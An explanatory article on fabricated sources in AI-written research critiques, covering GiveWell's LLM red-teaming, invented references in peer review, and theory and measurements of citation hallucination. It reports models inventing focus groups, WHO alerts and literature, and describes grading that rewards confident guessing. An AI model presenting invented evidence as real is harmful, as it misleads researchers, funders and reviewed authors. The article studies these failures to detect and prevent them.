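# Fabricated sources in AI-written research critiques: detection and prevention

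## What counts as a fabricated source in an AI-written critique?

A fabricated source is a study, report, focus group, official alert or other evidence that a text cites but that does not exist. Such sources appear in research critiques that organisations and reviewers ask AI systems to write. The system points to a weakness in the research and supports the objection with evidence that nobody collected.

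The AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produce text one small piece at a time. The program computes a probability for every piece that might come next, based on the text so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers train the program to compute these probabilities by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this writing contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements true or false. Later training turns the program into an assistant that follows instructions. It produces a reference to a journal article the same way it produces any other sentence. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citation validity, notes that references follow rigid templates, so an invented one can look just like a real one.

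In a research critique, the writer looks for errors, gaps or weak assumptions in a piece of research. One kind is a peer review, which an outside expert writes to help a journal or conference decide whether to publish the work. Another is a red-team report, which comes from deliberately attacking one's own work to find where it could be wrong.

People get critiques from language models in roughly three ways. The simplest is a chat prompt, in which the user attaches the report, perhaps with some background papers, and asks for weaknesses. GiveWell describes using this approach in *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025). A peer-review assistant builds the same request into a reviewing system. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, mention that the AI conference AAAI 2026 piloted one for initial reviews and committee summaries. The third way is a chain of model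 calls. For example, one call drafts objections about method, another looks for alternative explanations, and a last one merges the results. If an early call invents a study, the later calls receive it as part of their input.

All of these give the model the research under review, but not necessarily the outside evidence that a critic brings against it. If nobody supplies that evidence, the model can only produce it by closed-book generation, which means writing from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. The alternative is retrieval-based grounding, which means fetching documents first and having the model write from them and cite them. One critique can mix the two, quoting the attached report accurately in one line and citing a trial that doesn't exist in the next.

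### Hallucination depends on the reference

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or that nothing available to the model supports. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any statement that the summarised document did not support, even a true one, and it has since become a general word for confident factual error. The paper illustrates the conflict between these uses with a hypothetical model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies factual question-answering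 might not, because it is true.

Their remedy is to state what counts as truth before judging anything. The evaluator fixes a reference world (a document, a database, the facts at large), specifies which part of it is relevant to the task and what the model has access to, and sets a rule for which source wins when two conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. The wider wording above works better for critiques, because a checker usually can't prove that an invented focus group never happened, only that nothing supports it.

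A critique has to be accurate about the evidence that exists, the documents it cites, and the research it criticises. A sentence can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so a reader learns little from a count of "hallucinations" alone.

### Five faults

In an invented example, a charity publishes a report finding that free reading glasses raise pupils' test scores in a rural district, and asks a model to critique it. The model generates the objection that children soon stop wearing the glasses.

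A source is fabricated in the plain sense when it does not exist. For example, an AI-written critique might cite "Okello and Brandt (2023)" as a trial in which two-thirds of pupils had abandoned their glasses within six months, when no such trial took place. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 false references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. He put 66 of them in this class, with authors, title, venue and identifiers all made up. Like most published work on classifying false references, his study covers research papers rather than critiques. Of the works cited in this section, only those by GiveWell and by Lin and colleagues deal with critiques directly.

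A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets some of its details wrong. For example, a critique may cite a real trial but name the wrong second author and give a DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication online) belonging to a paper on corrosion. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, lists milder forms from the same conference, such as an initial expanded into a guessed first name, an extra co-author or a paraphrased title. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), summarising earlier measurements, reports that among references to real works the title is the most accurate field and the DOI the least accurate. A dead DOI alone is therefore weak evidence that a work does not exist. A working DOI also proves little, because Ansari describes references whose link opens a real paper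 other than the one cited, and a hurried reader may check only that the page loads.

Where corruption ends and fabrication begins is partly a matter of definition, and the counts move with it. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, compare five fields of a reference (title, authors, identifier or web address, venue, year) with the record in authoritative databases:

$$S_c = \prod_{k} \mathbb{I}\big(\text{Consistent}(m_k, \hat{m}_k)\big)$$

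Here $m_k$ is a field as the reference gives it, $\hat{m}_k$ is the same field in the database, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. Because the terms multiply, one mismatch makes the score zero and the reference counts as fake, although the matching rules allow for variants of a name and the usual gap between preprint and publication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, is much stricter about what counts, requiring that repeated manual searches find no valid record and that the reference contain verifiably fabricated bibliographic details; omissions alone do not count. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) calls a reference hallucinated if an average reader cannot work out in a reasonable time which paper it refers to.

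The glasses trial, cited with a wrong co-author and a stray DOI, is fake under the rule in *CiteAudit*. Under the other two rules it is a real source with errors, provided that the title is right. Jessica's distinction is the most useful for critiques because readers need to reach the evidence. Ansari's 27 partly corrupted references could fall on either side of it. He also reports that all 100 references combined more than one kind of failure, but that figure is partly a result of his method, which assigned every reference both a primary and a secondary category.

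An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for, and it can be worse than a reference with errors in it. For example, a critique might cite a real national survey for the claim that pupils abandon their glasses, when the survey only counted how many pupils owned a pair. A database lookup would not catch this, because the survey exists and the reference details are correct. Ansari concedes that the NeurIPS data would miss such cases, so his counts don't show how common they are.

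The model can also misstate the charity's own report, for example by objecting that the study had no comparison group when the report describes forty comparison schools. Lin and colleagues base their definition on this kind of error. They count a claim in a review as hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or does not support it, as when a reviewer falsely says that a paper lacks a baseline, the standard method against which a new one is compared. They start from nine broad types of error, including wrong numbers, faulty attribution and overgeneralisation, and exclude opinions, such as whether a paper is novel enough, because no passage in the paper can settle them. The definition works well for claims about the paper but not for claims about outside evidence. A reviewer who rightly points to an overlooked trial also writes something that the submitted paper does not support, and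 checking the paper alone cannot distinguish that trial from an invented one.

A critique can also give an unsupported number without citing any source. The critique here adds that abandonment "could cut the effect by 15–25%". GiveWell got the same range from an AI model, in a claim about cost-effectiveness that had no solid basis. Such a figure might be a fair guess, but it looks calculated, so the reader should ask for the calculation. For example, if a third of pupils stopped wearing their glasses halfway through the year, and the benefit built up evenly, the loss would be about 17%. A reader could then dispute the assumptions about how many pupils stopped and when, which isn't possible with only the range.

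These faults need different tests. An existence check, which looks for the cited source, exposes fabricated sources, and it also exposes corrupted references if it compares every field. A support check, which compares the critique's claims about a real document with its text, exposes both the misused survey and the misread report. Neither check helps with a number that has no source.

When software checks references, its errors can be measured by precision, the share of flagged items that are truly faulty, and by the false positive rate, the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. A detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. If 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, and a detector flags all 20 along with 5% of the 980 sound ones, it produces 49 false alarms. Only 20 of the 69 flagged references are then fabricated, a precision of 29%.

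### Evidence that no index lists

Existence checks work best on formal publications, but critiques often cite grey literature, which is evidence published outside journals or not published at all, such as agency notices, programme reports and focus-group notes. Citation indexes such as Google Scholar and PubMed mostly hold records of articles, books and conference papers. If a moderator asks a focus group of eight parents why their children leave their glasses at home, the only record may be some notes in a programme's files and a paragraph in a report to a donor. These have no DOI or volume number, and often no named author. An agency alert, such as a health ministry's recall of a batch of lenses, is public, but it goes out as a web page or an email to clinics, and the agency may later move or withdraw the page.

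A supposed journal article that appears in no index very probably does not exist, though GPTZero's staff still had to rule out archival sources and indexing delays before confirming a case. But a failed search doesn't suggest that a focus group was invented, because one would not expect to find a real focus group in an index either.

Definitions written for reference lists don't work well for focus groups. Shi and colleagues count a reference as fake when scholarly databases hold no matching entry, a rule that would label every genuine focus group fake along with the invented ones. *Testing Our Foundations* requires fabricated bibliographic details, and "focus groups in the northern district, 2024" has hardly any details to fabricate. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the claim stays "unknown" until somebody asks the people who would have run the groups.

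### A sound point with invented evidence

If a chatbot names the wrong winner of a literary prize, its answer is worthless, but a reader can often assess a critique's objection without the evidence cited for it. Okello and Brandt never ran a trial, yet children do break and lose glasses. The charity's records will show whether it replaces them, and a follow-up visit would show how many pupils still wear a pair. Whether a source is real is a separate question from whether the point is sound, and even a genuine, correctly cited trial of glasses for elderly tailors may have no bearing on schoolchildren.

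How much of an objection survives the loss of a fabricated source depends on what the source was supporting. Without the invented trial, the worry about abandonment remains as a hypothesis, but the "two-thirds" figure is gone, and with it any idea of the size of the problem. If the ministry never issued an alert about the lens, there is no known defect and the recall objection fails entirely. A reader can tell the two kinds of objection apart by deleting the cited evidence and checking whether what is left still gives a reason to object.

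Computer scientists have argued over the related question of whether invented references invalidate a research paper. After GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board told Goldman that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated", since authors might, for instance, have asked a model only to format a reference. Jessica replies that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result, however sound the rest of the paper, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. The programme chairs of the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 took a similar view when they rejected over 100 already accepted papers for citing non-existent literature. They called a citation "a formal assertion of a relationship between works". A later update sent the papers through the normal resubmission process. Ansari adds that a false reference stops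 readers from tracing a finding to its origin and can credit real people with work they never did.

The board is right that a proof can be valid even if its bibliography is not, but this doesn't answer Jessica's complaint, which is about what authors owe their readers. The harm an invented source does in a critique depends a good deal on who receives it. Staff who treat the critique as a list of things to look into lose some time on an invented study and may still gain a useful lead. Researchers whose paper is under peer review are worse off, because they have to respond to a study they cannot find, and the editor may think it is real. Lin and colleagues warn that false claims in reviews mislead the people who summarise the reviews and unfairly affect decisions. A reviewer who discovers an invented source should withdraw it even if the objection is a good one, and support the objection with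 whatever real evidence is left.

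## What have AI reviewers invented?

The fullest public account of invented evidence in AI-written critiques comes from GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches global health programmes and funds the ones it considers most cost-effective. Its staff had red teamed some of their own work by hand but didn't have time to do this for every programme. Between May and September 2025, they tried using language models as critics. They later published the procedure, the critiques they thought worth pursuing and notes on the claims they had checked.

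### How GiveWell ran the test

At first the staff gave a model one of GiveWell's published reports and asked for critiques. The results were mixed. The model often repeated concerns that the report already discussed, raised academic points with no bearing on cost-effectiveness, or exaggerated speculative problems. After trial and error and advice from more experienced users, the staff settled on a longer procedure.

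They first used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes up what it finds, to compile a 15–20 page overview of the academic literature on a programme. They gave this overview to a model acting as critic, together with GiveWell's published report and internal material such as grant documents and transcripts of calls with experts. The prompt asked for 20–30 unfiltered candidate critiques and told the model to go beyond anything its sources discussed, which may have encouraged invention. The model then had to check whether the report already covered each critique, estimate how much each could change the cost-effectiveness figure, and keep the best 15. Researchers who knew the programme then picked out the points that deserved more work.

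The staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro as critics, and by September found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful. They also ran the prompts in less depth on a few newer models and didn't change their view of the method.

The critic had a fresh literature summary and could have taken its evidence from there, but the instructions did not limit the critic to that material.

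GiveWell applied the procedure to six areas of its grantmaking:

| Programme | Critiques generated | Worth pursuing | Of these, new to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs for children | three runs, total not stated | 3 | 0 |
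| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

That makes 17 points out of at least 100 critiques, which fits GiveWell's estimate that it set aside about 85%. Staff had already thought of 11 of the 17, but none of those 11 were in the documents they gave the model. GiveWell took this as a sign that the models could find real problems. A reader of its forum post objected that a model might have picked up those points from GiveWell's other publications. GiveWell replied that they weren't in its public writings on those topics either, though the models could still have learned them from other people's work.

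### The focus groups and the alerts

One of the four water points concerned free chlorine dispensers, which people use to disinfect the water they collect. The model objected that free dispensers might weaken local officials' incentive to invest in piped water, and it cited "Kenya and Malawi focus groups from 2024" as evidence. When GiveWell's staff asked a follow-up question, the model answered that it could not substantiate the claim. They then made a quick scan of the literature and found no such focus group. (The published note says that the scan "did find any such focus group", evidently with a "not" missing.)

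GiveWell writes beside the critique that the evidence "appears to be fabricated", but states in its list of lessons that the focus groups don't exist. The cautious wording fits the checks better, because a literature scan could easily miss a genuine focus group, and the model's answer shows only that it had no support to offer, not that nobody held the groups. Still, there is no sign that they took place, and a critique should not cite them.

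GiveWell still considers the objection plausible, although the evidence cited for it was invented. It thinks the welfare costs could be substantial if chlorination delayed piped water by even two years, and it plans to ask local officials and experts about this. The invented groups made it seem that someone had already asked people in two countries and heard that such delays were happening. A reader who believed that might have skipped the interviews GiveWell now wants to hold.

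The other named fabrication came from the syphilis critique. The model warned that substandard or falsified benzathine penicillin G, the standard drug for treating syphilis in pregnancy, could make programmes less effective, and it cited World Health Organization (WHO) procurement alerts about the drug. Here too the model could not substantiate the claim when asked, and a quick scan of the literature found no such alerts. GiveWell writes that "we think" they were hallucinated. It is right to hedge, because the WHO publishes its own lists of alerts and research literature is not the obvious place to look for them.

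GiveWell also kept this concern. It expects the effect to be modest, but it had directed almost $30 million to syphilis programmes by October 2025 and felt it had spent too little time on treatment quality. The invented alerts would have made the concern look more urgent, because a real WHO alert would be a reason to find out at once whether a funded programme had bought the product, rather than just to read more about drug quality.

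Both inventions were grey literature. GiveWell attributes them only to "the AI", so they can't be used to compare the three models.

### Claims that held up

GiveWell found real support for some claims in the same outputs. One objection in the syphilis critique was that few male partners get treated, which leaves women at risk of reinfection. The critique cited studies in which fewer than 20% of partners attended. In its notes, GiveWell cites a 2020 study by Parkes-Ratanshi and colleagues in Kampala, Uganda, in which only 18.3% of the partners of pregnant women who tested positive received treatment. For a 2022 grant, GiveWell had estimated that 32% of treated women would be reinfected before their next birth. It now says it may be underestimating the problem if more than 80% of partners go untreated. The Deep Research overview also included syphilis studies that GiveWell's staff didn't know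 about, but it missed others that they later found in their own search.

The model argued that factory tests of bed nets may not show how strong the insecticide is by the time a family hangs the net. GiveWell found support in a 2021 paper by Skovmand and colleagues, which reports that nets may be shipped and stored at over 50 °C, hotter than the storage conditions used for product specifications. The paper supports the claim about temperature but doesn't establish that GiveWell overestimates the benefit of nets. GiveWell thinks this is possible, because the original trials may have had simpler and better-managed supply chains, but it also expects field monitoring to capture some of the damage.

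Sometimes GiveWell found evidence for only part of a critique. The model's one new point about water was that floods wash soil into the supply and make chlorine less effective. GiveWell found studies suggesting that floods add suspended solids and that these interfere with chlorine. The model also claimed that none of the trials measuring deaths took place during severe flood years, which GiveWell says it has not checked. A reader who checked the two supported claims might well assume the third was equally sound.

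A follow-up question could also strengthen a point. The malaria critique included the concern that a vaccine might work less well where local parasites differ from the strain it targets. The researchers were unfamiliar with the related concern that vaccination could favour resistant strains, so they asked the model for fuller reasoning and sources. GiveWell cites a 2015 study by Neafsey and colleagues in which the vaccine's efficacy over a year was 50.3% against parasites that matched it and 33.4% against those that did not. GiveWell found only limited evidence, mostly from modelling, that vaccination favours resistant strains.

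### No rate of fabrication

GiveWell does not say how often the models invented evidence. Its 85% figure covers critiques that seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions or that misunderstood its work, and GiveWell adds that some included hallucinated details. The figure is not a hallucination rate, because a critique could cite only real studies and still be irrelevant. It is not an upper limit on that rate either, because the minority of critiques that GiveWell kept included the piped-water objection, with its invented focus groups.

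GiveWell later estimated that about 30% of critiques were relevant as of December 2025, roughly double the earlier share. The estimate, which GiveWell calls a "rough guess" in its forum post, was an informal impression and not the result of systematic retesting. In its write-up, GiveWell attributes the improvement mainly to less hallucination and a better grasp of its research context, but in the forum post it mainly credits critiques that better match what it is looking for. Fabrication may well have fallen, but the 30% estimate doesn't measure by how much.

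Even a count of known fabrications would be hard to interpret, because the staff usually asked for sources only after deciding that a critique was credible. Asking for many citations at the start had produced worse critiques. Most of the discarded critiques therefore probably never had their evidence checked, and some may have offered none. A forum reader complained that the flood critique had come with no sources at all. GiveWell's write-up says that the AI "frequently hallucinated specific details", but it describes only the focus groups and the alerts, so the number of other fabrications is unknown.

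### Invented references in peer review

In peer review, researchers who did not ask for an AI critique can still receive invented sources. *‘ChatGPT-generated reading list’ sparks AI peer review debate* (Times Higher Education, 2023) describes an early case from ChatGPT's first months. Robin Bauwens, a management researcher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, had submitted a paper to a journal owned by Emerald Publishing. A reviewer rejected it and suggested that he read four literature reviews by Dutch academics. Bauwens had not heard of the reviews or their authors, although the reviews were supposedly in his field and the names suggested that the authors worked nearby.

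Bauwens said that he then "checked GPT-2", which confirmed that the suggestions were AI-generated fakes. GPT-2 is an older OpenAI model, and he probably meant a public detector built to recognise its output. Such a detector estimates whether a machine wrote a passage, and it cannot be used to check whether an article exists. Bauwens's own knowledge of the field is better evidence, since a specialist would be unlikely to miss four reviews by neighbouring colleagues. The article doesn't mention a search of journal databases, which would have been a more direct test, and it includes no comment from the reviewer. It is reasonable to infer that ChatGPT supplied the list, but this is not confirmed.

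The rest of the review seems to have been real work. The same reviewer had given constructive criticism in three earlier rounds, and Bauwens thought that even the last report came from someone who had read the paper. Perhaps the reviewer wrote the assessment and asked a chatbot only for further reading. The invented works implied that Bauwens had overlooked part of the literature in his field, whereas GiveWell's focus groups supported a claim about the world. He could not fix the supposed gap by reading the works, because they did not exist. He called sending authors deliberately false information a form of sabotage, although he thought a verbal warning would be enough. Emerald told Times Higher Education that its reviewers should not use ChatGPT or similar tools.

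More recent complaints centre on the 2026 edition of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Pam (2025), in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, reposted the opening of a report from the journal *Nature*. According to the report, dozens of academics had raised concerns on social media about papers and reviews submitted to the conference, flagging hallucinated citations and suspiciously long and vague feedback. This is evidence that the complaint was widespread, but the excerpt gives no count and no breakdown between papers and reviews.

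ICLR announced that very poor reviews with false claims or hallucinated references breached its code of ethics, and that it could reject the responsible reviewers' own submissions. It asked authors who had received such reviews to send the evidence confidentially to the senior reviewers handling their papers. Confidential reporting lets authors complain without antagonising their reviewers, but it also keeps the complaints out of public view.

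ICLR later reported that it had run two detectors of AI-written text on all 76,139 reviews, which came from 18,054 reviewers. It alerted the responsible area chair when both detectors classified a review as entirely machine-written. It also used software to look for references to nonexistent works in submitted papers, and people checked what the software flagged. ICLR describes no similar search of reviews and gives no count of invented references in them. Its detectors would probably have missed a review like the one Bauwens received, in which a person seems to have written most of the text and four references were false.

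A bad AI-written review need not contain any invented source. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes an ICLR submission on fine-tuning whose authors withdrew it after four rejections. They accused the reviewers of using AI without reading the paper, and said the experiments and methods that the reviews called missing or unspecified were in the main text and appendix. If they are right, the reviews misstated the paper, which an editor could confirm by checking it. *Personal experience with AI-generated peer reviews* describes two anonymous reports that its author believes a model wrote. Its abstract lists textual patterns, results from detection tools and simulations with ChatGPT as evidence. This evidence concerns who wrote the reports, and a model-written report could still cite only real work.

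Incidents like these can't show how common the problem is. Babker (2026) notes in *AI-assisted peer review*, a literature survey, that published estimates of hallucinated citations in peer review remain limited, and warns against overstating the risk. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring how common such citations are in *PRAIB*. They had five models without access to outside sources write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, and compared these with the original human reviews. A program picked out citations in standard academic formats and looked them up in three bibliographic databases.

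Four of the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, produced essentially no citations in those formats. The fifth, OpenReviewer, is a smaller model trained specifically to write reviews. It gave about one formal citation for every five reviews, and the databases confirmed 33% of them. Human reviewers gave about one for every nine reviews, and the databases confirmed 35%.

OpenReviewer didn't necessarily invent the other 67%. The databases don't cover every field or kind of publication, as Żurawicki and colleagues acknowledge, so a real work can fail the lookup. Human reviewers' citations failed it 65% of the time, and it is hard to believe that they invented that many, even if some of them used AI. The zeros for the general-purpose models don't show how much those models fabricated either. The paper calls them a "universal failure" to generate verifiable citations, but the program ignored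 informal mentions such as a surname followed by "et al.", so a review could name several non-existent studies in that style and still score zero. To get a fabrication rate from these reviews, someone would have to collect the informal mentions too, and then search by hand for every work that the databases failed to confirm.

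## Why does a model invent evidence, and how often?

A language model learns the form of a citation far more easily than the facts. The form is much the same in every reference list, while a particular study's title, authors and year may appear in the training text only a few times, or never. For their OpenAI paper on why models hallucinate, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, one from Harvard in 2005 and one from MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a machine-learning researcher, but wrong. Kalai finished "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

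General patterns can help a model produce a title that sounds like a dissertation in the field, but they can't determine the title of a particular dissertation. Invented references often mix specific facts with these general patterns. *GhostCite* describes them as combinations of real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) mentions an earlier study by Walters and Wilder in which fabricated citations often paired real authors with fictitious titles.

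If this account is right, a model that gets the same request several times should repeat the real works it has memorised and invent different ones each time. *GhostCite* found this pattern. Its stability score is one minus the ratio of different titles to total citations, so a model that never repeated a title would score zero. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real citations and 0.04 for invented ones, while DeepSeek's model scored 0.58 and 0.23. The real titles that recurred most were famous ones, such as the "U-Net" paper on medical images.

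### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical argument about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training and simply predict text. They start by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. In the sorting test, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the sorter if one marks a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The paper proves that

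$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of statements the sorter misjudges. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny, because every right date has 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in real text. Base-model training tends to keep $\delta$ small, since a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. So if a model can't learn from the training text to tell true statements from false ones on some subject, a well-calibrated base model will also write false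 ones.

How much of a subject is like this depends on how many of its facts are missing from the training text, which the paper estimates from the number of facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday it gives nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people the training text did not cover, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess these people's birthdays, and a guess is right one time in 365. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number still indicates how many others are missing.

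The theorem for such arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training statements, and $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. In the example, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the lower bound falls below 8%. The paper's rule of thumb, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination, therefore assumes a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about 20% in such a case, so with enough data the lower bound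 is close to the lowest achievable error rate.

The details of a reference to an obscure study, like a person's birthday, can't be worked out from general knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the theorem assumes that facts are random and independent of each other, whereas the titles of a researcher's papers tend to be related. The theorem also assumes that the training text has no errors, but real text contains false references. *GhostCite* describes a nonexistent 2018 paper on hardware security that several researchers had cited. A model could learn a reference like that by memorising its training text accurately.

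*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out another limit. In Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, which the newer argument extends, a "fact" is a statement found in the collection of documents from which the training text comes. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A true description of an unpublished focus group would count as a hallucination, just as an invented one would. The theory is therefore a better guide to published studies than to grey literature.

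The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text, in which people usually give an answer. Developers can train a base model to say it doesn't know more often, so hallucinations that persist after that training need a separate explanation.

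### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers tune them to do well on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore gain a point but cannot lose one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rating scale, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

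They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Suppose a model is 30% confident that a certain trial exists and the threshold is 0.75. The penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit the formula). The expected score for naming the trial is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. Without a penalty, the expected score is 0.3, so naming the trial scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

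The arithmetic is sound, but the paper reports no test of whether a model trained under the new rule hallucinates less. It also acknowledges that existing forms of later training have reduced some hallucinations, so test scores are not the only influence on developers. The argument is most persuasive as an explanation of why models so often fail to say "I don't know" when they could.

The same incentive applies to lists of objections. Suppose a critic has eight objections that are each 80% likely to be sound and twelve that are each 30% likely. If each sound objection earns a point and unsound ones carry no penalty, the critic should list all twenty, for an expected 10 points instead of 6.4 from the first eight alone. If each unsound objection loses 3 points, the first eight have an expected total of 1.6 points, and adding the other twelve would lower it by 21.6. A model receives no score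 while it writes a critique for a charity, so this incentive can affect the critique only through habits the model acquired in training.

### When the model recognises the name

Researchers have partly traced what makes a chatbot answer or decline a question about a named person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components were active when the model could recall facts about a person or film, and others when it could not. Altering these components changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. The researchers had found them in the base model, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

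Anthropic found a related circuit in its Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared questions about the athlete Michael Jordan with questions about an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When asked to name Batkin's sport in one word, the chat model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the same model worked as a base model and continued a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote that he played pickleball.

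In the chat model, a group of internal features associated with "can't answer" seems to be active by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". When it is about Batkin, those features stay inactive, and the model apologizes. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply.

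The circuit can also fail on citations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it said that it could not confidently name one. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, recognising Karpathy's name was enough to switch off the refusal even though the model had no correct paper to offer.

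The Karpathy answer misattributes a real paper, so it does not show how a model makes up a whole study. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

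Still, the finding suggests why a critique might be a risky setting. GiveWell's syphilis report is full of familiar names, including a standard drug and the World Health Organization. If such names suppress the default refusal, a model could go on to describe an alert about the drug whether or not its training text contained one. This is a guess, because GiveWell used commercial models and could not look inside them. (Internal signals of this sort might also help to detect invented sources, which is a separate use.)

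### How often models invent citations

The measured rates come from reference lists and literature reviews, not from critiques, and most are for closed-book generation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports published figures from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how researchers asked for the references.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a task close to normal academic use. In June 2025, they asked it for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations, and gave it no retrieved documents. The reviews covered three mental disorders, with a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments for each. The researchers searched for all 176 citations in Google Scholar and, if that failed, in other databases, journal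 issues and publishers' websites. They counted a citation as real if its title and authors closely matched an existing publication, even if other details were wrong.

By this rule, 35 of the 176 citations, or 20%, were fabricated. Another 64 referred to real works but contained errors, so 99 citations, or 56%, were flawed. The figure in the paper's abstract, "nearly two-thirds", is too high. GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

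*GhostCite* tested many more models on a more artificial task. Its researchers asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 citations. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and rejected the citation if it found no title that was at least 90% similar. The researchers then checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected citations by hand. All the accepted citations were real, and 98% of the rejections were correct.

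The headline range runs from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, but these figures combine runs with web search switched on and off. The rates with search off are the relevant ones here:

| Model | Invalid citations, search off |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2% |
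| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% |
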